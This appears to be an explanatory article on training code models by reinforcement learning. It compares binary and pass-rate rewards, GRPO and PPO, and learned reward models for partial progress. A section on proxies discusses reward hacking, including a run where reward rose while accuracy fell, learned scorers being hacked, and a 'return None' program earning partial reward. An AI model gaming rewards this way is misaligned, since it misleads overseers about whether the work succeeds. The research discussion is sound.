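# Learned reward models for partial progress on code: do dense intermediate rewards stabilise or distort training?

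## How code models are trained by reward, and why the reward is often zero

Reinforcement learning from unit tests trains language models to write programs. The model attempts a programming task, a computer runs automatic checks (unit tests) on the attempt, and a training algorithm uses the results to make successful attempts more likely. The method needs tests but no worked solutions. Its weakness is that a program usually earns a reward only if it passes every test. On a hard task, a model can fail dozens of times in a row and receive zero reward each time, so the rewards don't show which attempt came closest to passing.

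One proposed remedy is a learned reward model for partial progress, a second model trained to grade unfinished or imperfect code so that nearly correct attempts earn more than attempts that are far from correct. Some researchers expect this to make training faster and steadier, while others expect the code-writing model to drift towards programs that earn good grades but do not work. Much of the disagreement depends on how training converts a reward into a change in the model.

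### From attempt to update

The policy is the code-writing model under training. Given a task and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), draws one, and repeats. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. For a short exercise, the rollout is a single program. For a software agent, which works inside a code repository with tools, it is a long sequence of actions. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the policy proposes an action and the environment executes it and returns the output, until the agent stops or exhausts its budget of turns or text. The tests run only after the loop ends.

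In each round of training, the policy produces several rollouts for every task in a batch, and the tests score each rollout to give its reward. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward to get the advantage, which is positive for rollouts that beat the baseline and negative for those that fell short. It then updates the policy's weights to make the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The updated policy produces the next batch of rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) ran such a cycle for 10,400 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step.

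In the simplest case, where every rollout feeds exactly one update, the weights move in the direction

average over attempts of (advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the attempt).

An attempt with an advantage of zero therefore contributes nothing, however instructive a human programmer might find it.

### A small example

In an invented example, the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value of a list, or None if there is none. Of the ten tests, two use lists with fewer than two distinct values, three use lists whose maximum occurs more than once, three use ordinary lists, and two use lists of 100,000 items whose maximum occurs once. The policy makes four attempts, all with the right function name and argument.

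| Attempt | Too few values (2) | Repeated maximum (3) | Ordinary (3) | 100,000 items (2) | Passed | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound method, missing import | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/10 | Imports |
| B: returns sorted(nums)[-2] | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5/10 | Edge cases |
| C: sound method, quadratic time | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8/10 | Complexity |
| D: always returns None | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/10 | The task itself |

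Attempt A uses heapq, a standard Python module for picking out the largest items, but never imports it. The program returns None for a list with too few values before it reaches the heapq call, so it passes the two tests with such lists and crashes on the other eight. Adding the one-line import would make it correct.

Attempt B sorts the list and takes the second item from the end. For the list 9, 9, 4, this gives 9 instead of 4, and for a list with one item it crashes. The approach works on ordinary lists but doesn't handle edge cases, which are unusual inputs that the task description only implies or mentions in passing.

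Attempt C would give the right answer on every list if it had enough time, but it compares each item with every other. On a list of 100,000 items, that means about ten billion comparisons, so it exceeds the time limit. Tests include such large inputs deliberately. DeepSeek-AI, for example, had a language model write generators for inputs big enough to push slow programs over the limit.

Attempt D contains no method at all. It passes two tests because None happens to be the right answer there.

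### Binary reward and pass-rate reward

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, give the two standard rewards in a common notation. Suppose a task has K tests, and let sₖ be 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it does not. Then

pass-rate reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

binary reward = 1 if the pass-rate reward equals 1, otherwise 0.

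The four attempts above earn pass-rate rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, but each earns a binary reward of 0. Binary reward is a sparse reward on any task that the policy seldom solves, because it is zero for most attempts and arrives only at the end. Pass-rate reward is a dense reward because it distinguishes between failed attempts.

Two kinds of tests check a repair to existing software. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and check the behaviour that the repair should add, while pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and check that the repair breaks nothing. *SWE-Master* (2026), a project on training software agents, gives a patch a reward of 1 if it passes every test of both kinds, and 0 otherwise.

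### Group comparison: GRPO and PPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) takes its baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same task. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for mathematical problems, and it has since become a common choice for code. The policy makes N attempts at one task, with rewards r₁ to r_N, and the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

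Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, trains another model, called a value function, alongside the policy. The value function is usually similar in size to the policy and predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. PPO computes advantages from these predictions and the rewards, so it does not need a group of attempts at the same task.

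GRPO saves the memory and computation of the extra model. It also avoids training a value function to be accurate at every token, which Shao and colleagues note is hard when only the last token of an attempt receives a reward. But GRPO depends on rewards varying within the group. If all N attempts earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Attempts A to D form such a group under binary reward, but under pass-rate reward their rewards differ, so the policy changes.

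### How often there is no update

Suppose one attempt in 100 at some task succeeds. A group of 16 then contains no success with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. In roughly six groups out of seven the policy spends 16 attempts on the task and learns nothing from them. For a success rate p and a group of n independent attempts, the general formula is

chance of no update = pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ,

where the first term covers the case in which every attempt succeeds. On hard tasks that term is negligible, and the chance of no update runs as follows.

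| Success rate per attempt | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses the figures for groups of 8 at success rates of 10% and 5% to justify partial credit, while Pu and colleagues use the same formula to argue for larger groups. By that formula, an 80% chance of an informative group requires about 32 attempts at a 5% success rate, about 160 at 1% and about 1,600 at 0.1%. Making 1,600 attempts is hardly practical for an agent when each one takes dozens of turns.

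Rare successes also make updates uneven. Pu and colleagues calculate that when exactly one attempt in a group of n succeeds, its advantage is √(n−1) and that of each failure is −1/√(n−1). In a group of 16, the successful attempt gets +3.87 and every other attempt gets −0.26. The gradient then depends largely on a single program, so the update also reinforces that program's accidental features.

The success rate itself depends on the policy and on the tasks. Five benchmarks, or standard task sets, recur in the experiments on partial credit:

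- HumanEval: short Python functions to write from a description.
- MBPP: 974 small Python programming tasks.
- LiveCodeBench: contest-style programming problems sorted by date, of which Li and colleagues used 1,055 from May 2023 to April 2025.
- SWE-bench Verified: 500 human-validated issues from 12 open-source Python repositories, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels "Flawed".
- SWE-bench Pro: a benchmark of software-engineering tasks that OpenAI recommended in February 2026 in place of SWE-bench Verified.

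Direct measurements of reward sparsity are less common than calculations of it. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, a very small model, with GRPO on 200 MBPP tasks in groups of four. Of all attempts, 83% earned zero reward, and 74% of groups produced no update. If every attempt had had the same 17% chance of success, a little under half of the groups would have produced no update. The actual share was probably higher because some tasks were easy and others were out of reach, and early in training nearly all were out of reach. Training began with about 600 steps of almost no reward. An average success rate therefore understates the problem on the hard tasks, which are the ones the model can still learn from.

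A one-billion-parameter model on elementary exercises is an extreme case, and a current large model would solve most of MBPP on the first try. But developers move on to harder tasks as models improve, and the formula depends only on the success rate, not on model size.

Agents can receive zero reward for reasons other than bad code. In *SWE-Master*, agents sometimes never submitted a patch because they kept re-checking their work or wrote tests that were too strict to satisfy. These attempts received zero reward despite partial progress, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. Crashes in the test infrastructure would have added more zeros, but the project excluded the affected attempts from the updates. Some apparent sparsity therefore comes from infrastructure failures or time limits, which a grader of code quality would not fix.

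### Rules, learned scorers and the unit of grading

A rule-based reward comes from a fixed procedure, such as compiling the program or running its tests, while a learned reward comes from a model trained to output a grade. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, stresses that rewards from compilers and tests are deterministic and do not depend on any model, whereas learned rewards depend on one and may drift as models change. The survey also describes rewards based on similarity to a reference solution, which suit code fragments that cannot be run.

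Whether a reward is dense is separate from whether it is learned. Pass-rate reward, for example, is dense but rule-based, while a learned scorer that only labels finished programs right or wrong may be nearly as sparse as the tests it imitates. The case for using learned scorers in training depends on whether they can detect differences that the tests cannot, such as that a failing program lacks only an import or that a half-written program is already heading for a timeout.

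Scorers also differ in what they grade. An outcome reward model grades a finished attempt, while a process reward model (PRM) grades each step, which may be a line, a function or an agent's action. Shao and colleagues show how GRPO handles each. With outcome grading, every token in the attempt receives the same advantage, so the missing import in attempt A lowers the advantage of the sound lines too. With process grading, GRPO first normalises all step grades across the group. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised grades from its own step to the end of the attempt, so each step is credited or penalised for later steps but not for earlier ones.

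In practice, each name covers some variety. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the classic outcome models output a probability of success at every token, although their training labels come only from the final answer, and that a PRM's labels often record whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily mean the attempt is on the right path. This difference matters for code because a program can fail even when every line is correct, as attempt C does. A scorer that predicts final success has a different problem, which PPO's value function shares. DeepSeek-AI observe that models with long chains of reasoning often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial response.

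### Proxies and reward hacking

Passing tests is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal, which is a program that does what the user asked. Even a full test suite can pass a wrong program or fail a correct one. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) examined software-agent training tasks that had already passed a basic check that they ran. On nearly a third of them, a plausible but wrong patch still earned full reward. A closer review then rejected 10,361 tasks, 9,379 of them because of their tests.

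Tests also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew support from a benchmark the company had published in August 2024, because solutions had leaked into training data and many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that marked working solutions as wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement, are broken.

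Binary reward inherits these faults. Partial credit adds another source of error, because it uses the share of tests passed, or a scorer's grade, to estimate how close an attempt is to a correct program. In the example, attempts A and D both earn 0.2, though A needs one more line and D needs the whole program written. A learned scorer might tell them apart, but it would make errors of its own.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. Errors in a proxy are more dangerous in training than in a one-off exam, because each update reinforces whatever earned the reward and the next batch contains more of it. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from small-scale training runs, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. DeepSeek-AI declined to use learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic because they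 had seen such models hacked in large-scale training, and because retraining the scorers would have taken a lot of computation. They did use one for helpfulness, where no test exists, but only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

Attempt D is a small, unintentional example of reward hacking, since it ignores the list entirely and still earns some reward. If every other attempt in its group had scored zero, pass-rate reward would give only D a positive advantage, and the update would make "return None" more likely.

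## Scorers that predict whether unfinished code can still succeed

Attempts A and D in the earlier example earn the same pass-rate reward, but adding an import below the function would still fix A, while code added inside D's function could never run. One family of learned scorers is meant to capture this difference by taking a prefix, meaning the code or the agent's actions up to some point, and estimating the chance that the attempt will still succeed.

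Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, write down the ideal score for a coding agent, and the same definition works for a single program:

value of a prefix = probability that the finished attempt earns a reward of 1 when the policy continues from that prefix.

PPO's value function is also meant to estimate the probability of success, but most of the scorers below learn before the policy's training starts, from labels that researchers produce for the purpose. Producing these labels is the hard part, because a finished attempt shows only one outcome and the probability can't be observed directly.

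### CodeRL's critic

*CodeRL* (2022) was an early effort to get more than pass or fail from a test run. Its policy, a 770-million-parameter model, received −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that ran but failed a test, and +1.0 for one that passed every test. These rewards distinguish some failures from others but don't always rank them usefully. For example, attempt A crashes and would receive −0.6, which is lower than the −0.3 for attempt D, which is empty but runs without crashing.

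Since one wrong token can break a program, the method also has a critic, a smaller model that divides the result among the tokens. The critic takes the task description and a whole program and predicts which of the four outcomes the tests will return. Internally it represents each token as a list of numbers, merges these lists into one, and bases its prediction on the merged list. Once the critic is trained, *CodeRL* applies the same final layer to each token's own list, which yields four probabilities per token. It then weights the update for each token as follows:

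weight of token t = (reward of the program − baseline reward) × critic's probability, at token t, of the outcome that actually occurred.

*CodeRL* compares each program's reward with a baseline, which is the reward of the program the policy writes when it always chooses the most probable token. If a program crashes, the tokens where the first critic assigns a high probability to a crash receive most of the penalty. This critic only distributes a known result across the program. A second critic, which distinguishes only passing from failing, predicts whether unfinished code will pass. When the policy has written a program that passes the example tests in the task description, the second critic scores every prefix of it. *CodeRL* then cuts the program where the score is highest and has the policy rewrite the rest.

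*CodeRL* treats each token as a step. The labels require almost no extra computation, because the tests run on every program anyway, but each label applies to a whole program. Training corrects the critic only when it mispredicts a program's result, so its token-level probabilities may or may not point to the actual mistake.

### Labelling a prefix by trying to finish it

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, produce labels for the prefixes themselves. The team, from ByteDance and Oregon State University, treats each line as a step and trains a PRM on labels from the following procedure:

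1. The policy writes a program for a task.
2. The procedure keeps the lines up to a chosen cut and discards the rest.
3. The policy writes up to K = 20 new endings for this prefix.
4. The tests run on each completed program. If any of them passes every test, the prefix gets the label +1, and otherwise −1.
5. A binary search chooses the next cut, later in the program after a +1 and earlier after a −1, until it has found the first bad line.
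6. Every prefix that ends before the first bad line gets +1, and every other prefix gets −1.

Dai and colleagues illustrate the search with a five-line program in which the third line passes the check and the fourth fails it. The code below, invented to fit that case, is attempt B with a check on the list's length.

| Line | Code | How the label arises | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | def second(nums): | Inferred from line 3 | +1 |
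| 2 | nums = list(nums) | Inferred from line 3 | +1 |
| 3 | nums.sort() | First cut: an ending passes | +1 |
| 4 | if len(nums) > 1: return nums[-2] | Second cut: all 20 endings fail | −1 |
| 5 | return None | Inferred from line 4 | −1 |

The search begins in the middle, at line 3. Sorting the list does no harm, since an ending that removes duplicates before picking the second-largest value passes all the tests. The search therefore moves to lines 4 and 5 and cuts the code after line 4. By then the function returns 9 for the list 9, 9, 4, whatever comes after, so all 20 endings fail and line 4 is the first bad line. Line 5 also gets −1, although nothing is wrong with it, because the label describes all the code up to that point.

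Testing all five prefixes separately would take up to 100 endings. The search needs at most 40 here, and fewer if an ending passes early, because it then moves on. A 50-line program needs at most six cuts. Labelling still takes a lot of computation. The training data included about 30,000 coding problems, and the team drew programs from four versions of the policy. Even one program per problem from each version, with five cuts per program, would require up to 12 million endings, each with its own test run.

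The shortcut assumes that anyone who can finish the program from its first three lines can also finish it from the first two, by writing the third line again. This is true of a perfect programmer, but a policy with 20 tries can fail by chance, and one such failure mislabels several lines. Suppose that 5% of all completions from line 3 would pass. All 20 tries then fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. When they do, the search moves back to lines 1 and 2, and lines 3, 4 and 5 all get −1.

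### What the label measures

Training minimises the squared error, (score − label)², averaged over all prefixes. Dai and colleagues found that this worked better than cross-entropy, the more usual loss for yes-or-no labels. The score that minimises squared error is the average label, so if q is the chance that a prefix gets +1, the ideal score is 2q − 1. However, q is the chance that at least one of 20 endings passes, which is much higher than the chance that any given ending passes. For a directly tested prefix, the two are related as follows.

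| Share of endings that pass | Chance of the label +1 | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | −0.64 |
| 5% | 64% | 0.28 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.98 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

A line of code that cuts the policy's chance of success from 90% to 20% therefore barely changes the score. The scorer can detect when a program has become nearly hopeless, but it can hardly distinguish a fair chance of success from a very good one.

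The label also depends on the model that writes the endings. A −1 means that this policy failed 20 times, but a stronger policy might have finished the same prefix easily. A very strong policy creates the opposite problem, because it can write a passing ending for almost any prefix. In the five-line example, it could leave the faulty function alone and define a correct one with the same name underneath. Python would use the later definition, the tests would pass, and line 4 would get +1. A prefix's label can therefore change as training improves the policy. To cover a range of policy strengths, Dai and colleagues took their four versions of the policy at even intervals from an earlier training run that had no PRM.

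Training the PRM on more labels did not always help. The team sorted programs into those that passed immediately, those that failed but had a recoverable prefix, and those for which the search found no recoverable prefix. They trained PRMs on different selections of these programs and used each PRM to train Doubao-Lite, a ByteDance model about the size of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. Doubao-Lite solved 28.2% of LiveCodeBench when trained without a PRM, but only 26.9% with a PRM trained on all the data. It solved 29.8% when the PRM was trained only on failed programs with a recoverable prefix, and 27.8% when the PRM's training data excluded tasks where the search found no recoverable prefix in any attempt.

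A likely reason is that only the recoverable programs contain both labels. Every line gets +1 in a program that passes and −1 in a hopeless one. A scorer can fit such data by recognising easy and hard tasks, without learning where programs go wrong. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest that the PRM learns little beyond memorisation when all attempts at a task pass or all fail. The comparison covers only one policy, so the size of the gap may differ for others.

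### Functions as steps

Scoring every line of a program is slow when there are hundreds of them. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses functions as steps instead. It prompts the policy to write the main function first and the helper functions after it, each with a short description of its purpose. A prefix then ends after a complete function, a more natural place to judge a program than the middle of a loop.

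The label, called a soft label, is the share of sampled endings that pass. On average it equals the probability that the model writing the endings will complete the prefix successfully, so it distinguishes a fair chance of success from a very good one. It is still noisy. With 20 endings and a true probability of 50%, the typical error is about 11 percentage points.

Tests label finished programs far more reliably than sampling labels unfinished ones, so the method uses finished programs to reduce this noise. Training alternates between updating the scorer on the noisy labels for partial programs and adjusting those labels. To adjust them, the method measures the updated scorer's error on finished programs, works out how each noisy label contributed to that error, and changes the labels to reduce it.

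Zhang and colleagues tested the scorer by having it choose between programs, without training a policy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote four programs for each of 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems, and the scorer chose one. The chosen programs solved 80.9% of the problems, compared with 80.2% for a scorer without label correction, 79.4% for an outcome reward model and 77.1% for o4-mini alone. The 0.7-point gain from label correction is one problem out of 131.

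*FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a fuller paper from the same group, gives firmer evidence for the scorer as a whole. The evaluation used 454 problems, eight programs per problem and four other policies. The scorer beat an outcome reward model by 0.9 to 2.7 points. These are modest gains in choosing among finished programs, which is easier than guiding training.

The labels in *FunPRM* still have two sources of noise. Three models wrote the programs, but Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote all the endings, so the label on a partial program by o4-mini reflects whether Qwen3-Coder could finish it. The correction also favours labels that make the scorer accurate on finished programs, which doesn't guarantee accuracy on unfinished ones. Using functions as steps has a separate limit, because some hard problems have solutions with only one function. For these, the scorer grades the whole program at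 once, as an outcome reward model does.

### Altering correct code

Sampling many endings for every cut is the most compute-intensive part of the methods above. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, avoid it by starting from programs that already work. Their system, PRLCoder, labels every prefix of a reference solution as positive. A teacher model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, then rewrites one line at a time, either mutating it to change what it does or refactoring it, which should preserve what it does. PRLCoder runs the tests on the whole program with the rewritten line in place. It labels the prefix ending with that line as positive if the program passes and negative otherwise.

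Each step is again a line, but each label now takes one rewrite and one test run. The procedure produced 8,401 labelled prefixes from 374 MBPP tasks, and 4,732 of them were positive. Unlike the completion method, it requires a correct solution for every task.

The most visible source of noise was the tests. MBPP has three per task, and Ye and colleagues found that some altered programs passed them despite containing errors. They used language models to write more tests, which reduces the problem but makes the labels depend on the quality of the generated tests.

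A less obvious source of noise is that PRLCoder tests each altered line only with the original solution's ending. Suppose a correct solution sorts the distinct values in ascending order and returns the second from the end. If the teacher changes the sort to descending order, the program returns the second-smallest value and fails. The prefix gets a negative label even though a different last line would make the program correct. Dai and colleagues' method would probably give the same prefix +1. PRLCoder's labels therefore show whether a line fits one particular solution, rather than whether the program can still succeed. The training mistakes also come from the teacher, and the policy may make different ones.

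### From failed code back to the plan

Many models write out a plan in ordinary language before they write code. *CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) treats each thought in the plan as a step. A search procedure generates alternative thoughts from the task description, extends them into chains and turns the chains into programs. Each thought's score is the average test pass rate of all the programs that descend from it. In the paper's example, three programs from one thought pass 52%, 0% and 10% of the tests, so that thought scores 0.21. Each program's test run helps to label every thought that led to it, which reduces the computation needed per label.

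Unusually, the scorer also receives a program written from the task and the thoughts, along with the results of running that program, including error messages. Li, Dai and colleagues argue that this extra input is essential. They trained a second PRM the way PRMs for mathematics are usually trained, with right-or-wrong labels and no execution results. When they used it to choose among candidate programs, it did no better than random rewards.

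The two PRMs differed in both labels and input, but another experiment in the paper suggests that the input mattered more. When the team kept the execution results but replaced pass rates with right-or-wrong labels, the share of fully solved problems hardly changed. Existing PRMs trained wholly or partly on mathematics also did poorly. The programs they chose solved 37 or 38 of 100 introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks, while those chosen by CodePRM solved 54.

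Dai and colleagues' PRM and *FunPRM* both brought some benefit without using execution results, so the negative finding does not apply to every scorer that lacks them. But they grade code, whereas CodePRM grades plans, and a good plan can still lead to a bad program. This is also the main source of noise in CodePRM's labels, since a sound thought loses credit whenever the model implements it badly. The random-reward result also concerns selection among candidates, and Li, Dai and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

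Zhang and colleagues point out that CodePRM cannot grade a partial program, because it relies on execution results and a partial program has none. It needs a complete program first and then traces that program's failure back to the plan, which makes it closer to *CodeRL*'s first critic than to a scorer that forecasts whether unfinished code can succeed.

### Tracing where an agent's run went wrong

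For a software agent, a step is an action, such as opening a file, editing it or running a test, together with its result. Sampling 20 endings at every cut takes far more compute here, because each ending can involve dozens more actions. *FLARE* (2026) describes a labelling pipeline called RADAR, which uses full reruns more sparingly and treats failed and successful runs differently.

For a failed run, a language model receives the agent's patch, a correct reference patch, the failing tests and a summary of every step. It identifies where the two patches differ in behaviour and works backwards to the earliest step where the wrong assumption appeared. It then labels each step as safe, trivial or critical and assigns any error to one of 16 types, such as misunderstood requirements or missing validation. This labelling requires some model calls but no new runs.

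The pipeline takes a successful run and inserts an error at an important step, such as the one where the agent makes its plan. The agent then continues from that point several times, and the share of continuations that still solve the task is the recovery rate. The pipeline labels the error critical if this rate is at or below a fixed threshold, and trivial otherwise. The recovery rate estimates the value of the damaged prefix, so it depends on the agent that continues and on its budget, as in Dai and colleagues' method.

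The labels for failed runs use information the scorer will not have during a live run, such as the reference patch, so RADAR rewrites each explanation to use only the task and the steps so far, and checks it for leaks. The scorer, a version of the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, learns to output a severity, an error type and an explanation.

*FLARE* includes an audit of label noise, which is rare in this literature. Three software engineers and GPT-5 reviewed 608 diagnoses. After settling their disagreements, they found that 6.1% had the wrong severity, 8.6% of those marked critical should not have been, and ten contained leaked information. These rates are low, but the reviewers judged each diagnosis from the task and the steps so far, so the audit shows that the labels are plausible at that point, not that a step marked critical caused the failure. Testing that would require rerunning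 the task with the step corrected.

The grades look weaker when tested against actual results. The pipeline's developers combined the step grades into a score for each of 18,000 complete runs. In a random pair of one passing and one failing run, the passing run scored higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's cost figures exclude labelling and training the scorer, so they don't show whether RADAR is cheaper overall than sampling.

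### Predicting an agent's result before the run ends

Yao and colleagues try to predict the final result without finishing the run. They argue that labelling by sampled endings is impractical for long agent runs, and their figures support this. Full runs in their training experiment averaged about 60 turns, so labelling a single prefix at turn 40 with 20 sampled endings would take about 400 more turns.

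Contextual Early Reward uses a language model as a judge instead of training a value model. The judge grades the first part of a run against a rubric of weighted criteria, and the early reward is the weighted average of the grades. The criteria cover how the agent is working, such as whether it has located the relevant code or recovered from an unproductive direction. For use in training, a stronger model writes a separate rubric for each task by comparing earlier runs that passed with ones that failed. The method keeps a rubric only if it improves the ranking of those runs, then adjusts the weights to improve the ranking further.

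The scorer grades the prefix as a whole, up to 40 turns in the training experiment. Each task first needs a set of finished and tested runs, plus three rounds of rubric writing and judging. After that, new runs can stop at turn 40, and the reward can be computed without tests.

Such a score need not be a correct probability. If it is too high by the same amount for every attempt in a group, subtracting the group mean removes the error. Choosing the best attempt requires only that the scores put the attempts in the right order. Yao and colleagues report how often the judge ordered two prefixes correctly, using pairs in which one run passed the tests and the other failed. On held-out pairs from earlier runs, adjusting the weights raised agreement with the tests from 66% to 73%. During training, agreement averaged 60.9% over 21,938 pairs and at times fell to 54%, close to chance.

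Part of this disagreement is unavoidable. A prefix with a 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten, so a failure doesn't mean the judge was wrong. If two prefixes have true values of 60% and 40% and exactly one succeeds, it is the better one only 69% of the time (0.36 / 0.52), which is the most even a perfect scorer could reach on such pairs. The 60.9% figure therefore understates the judge's accuracy, but nobody knows by how much, because the true values are unknown.

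Choosing among unfinished runs tests the judge more directly. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy began eight runs per task, the judge chose one after 20 turns, and the policy completed it. In this test the judge wrote its own rubrics, using lessons from other tasks. With Nemotron 3 Ultra as the policy, the chosen runs solved 64.8% of tasks, against 58.6% for a random choice and 76.2% for a perfect one. With Qwen 3.6 27B, the figures were 68.6%, 64.5% and 78.6%. The judge closed about a third of the gap between random and perfect choice, so the first 20 turns do contain information about the result.

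Yao and colleagues offer an explanation based on reading the runs. Agents often correct small mistakes, for instance by opening a more relevant file, but they rarely abandon a wrong diagnosis of a bug, so the result is partly settled early. If later agents become better at revising a wrong diagnosis, early prediction will become harder.

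## Scorers that grade named properties such as signatures, edge cases and complexity

Some learned scorers grade named properties of the code, such as whether the program imports what it uses, has the required signature, handles edge cases and runs fast enough. Unlike a forecast that an attempt has a 30% chance of success, such a grade points to a particular defect and doesn't depend on which model would finish the program. But a program can have every listed property and still be wrong, or lack one and need only a one-line fix.

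Ordinary programming tools can do part of this grading without a learned scorer. A parser reads the structure of code without running it, a type checker compares the kinds of values a function expects with the kinds it receives, and a profiler measures a program as it runs. How much judgement is still needed varies by property.

### Imports

A parser can list the names a program uses and the modules it imports, so a simple tool can report that attempt A uses heapq without importing it. This check is nearly exact, but it can fail when a program creates names as it runs or imports everything from a module. It takes judgement to decide whether a library suits the task, or whether a missing import is a slip or the result of mixing up two libraries.

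Attempt A fails this check although it is nearly right, while B, C and the empty D pass because they use no modules.

The closest published case of rewarding imports in reinforcement learning is *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), which trains agents to write programs that train machine-learning models. The natural reward is the trained model's performance on test data, but this reward stays at zero unless every step from loading the data onwards works. The paper therefore gives partial credit for importing libraries, loading data, building the model, training it and running it on the test data. A frozen copy of the original language model inserts print statements into the agent's program, and text matching on the output determines how far the program got. The program earns credit for imports once it runs them, even if the code after them is worthless.

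### Signatures

A function's signature is its name, its parameters and, where the code declares them, the types of its inputs and output. A parser can compare the name and the number of parameters with the task description, and a type checker can confirm that callers pass the declared types. Python doesn't require type declarations, so the type checker often has less to check. Neither tool can determine whether the function is allowed to alter a list it receives, or whether the user expects None or an error when there is no answer.

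All four attempts have the right signature, so a bonus for it would raise all four rewards equally and cancel out in GRPO's comparison. Yao and colleagues instruct models writing rubrics to exclude criteria like this, which apply equally to everything being compared.

The signature matters more when one attempt gets it wrong. If attempt C had named its function second_max, the tests would have had nothing to call, and its pass rate would have dropped from 0.8 to 0. A signature check would have identified the name as the cause. Tests can also miss a signature error. In a large repository, a repair that adds a required parameter can work where the author tried it but break callers that no test covers.

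### Edge cases

Running a program shows how it behaves on a given input, if it finishes. Deciding which inputs are edge cases, and what the right output is for each, requires reading the task. A parser can find a line that checks the length of the list, but it can't determine whether that check is the right one. For example, the earlier five-line version of attempt B checks the length but still mishandles a repeated maximum.

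Attempt D satisfies the property on the two lists with too few values, but only by accident. In Attempt A, a missing import hides a method that handles a repeated maximum correctly, so a test run can mix two properties. A scorer that reads the code could give A full marks for edge cases and none for imports, whereas the tests return one failure for both. This is probably the best argument for training a scorer to grade properties by reading the code.

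### Complexity

Complexity can mean how fast the running time grows with the size of the input or how tangled the code is. A common measure of the second is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program.

A parser can calculate cyclomatic complexity exactly, and a profiler can measure running time on a given input. Neither establishes how running time grows with input size across all inputs, and no procedure can do so for every program. Measurements at several sizes give a good estimate. If attempt C takes a hundred times as long on a list ten times as long, its running time is probably quadratic. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. If lists have at most 1,000 items, C would need about a million comparisons and would pass easily.

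Attempt D does best on both measures because it has one path and takes the same tiny amount of time on every list. Attempt C does best of the four on the tests, but it is the only one that is too slow.

### How the weights change the ranking

A scorer that grades several properties has to combine the grades, usually as a weighted average. A careful reader might give the four attempts the grades below. Five of the tests use inputs with too few values or a repeated maximum, and the edge-case grade is the share of those five that the program would pass if its imports were in place.

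| Property | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge cases | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Running time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Different weights then produce different winners.

| Weights | A | B | C | D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for each property | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | D |
| Edge cases 0.6, running time 0.2, others 0.1 each | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 | A |
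| Imports 0.4, edge cases 0.4, others 0.1 each | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.76 | C |
| Pass rate 0.5, each property 0.125 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.53 | C |

With equal weights on each property, the empty program, D, scores highest. GRPO's normalisation would enlarge this error by turning D's lead of 0.1 into an advantage of +1.73, the same as if only D had solved the task.

D scores at least as well as B on all four properties, so no weighting of them can rank B above D. But B returns the right answer on ordinary lists, while D ignores its input. None of the properties measures whether the program does its main task. Adding the pass rate to the score corrects this but ranks A last, even though A is the easiest to repair.

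Masud and colleagues recommend using preference-based scores only for secondary goals and, where possible, awarding them only when the program runs correctly. Under that rule, D would receive no reward, but neither would A, B or C, so a group with no correct program would again produce no update.

### Search guided by measured complexity

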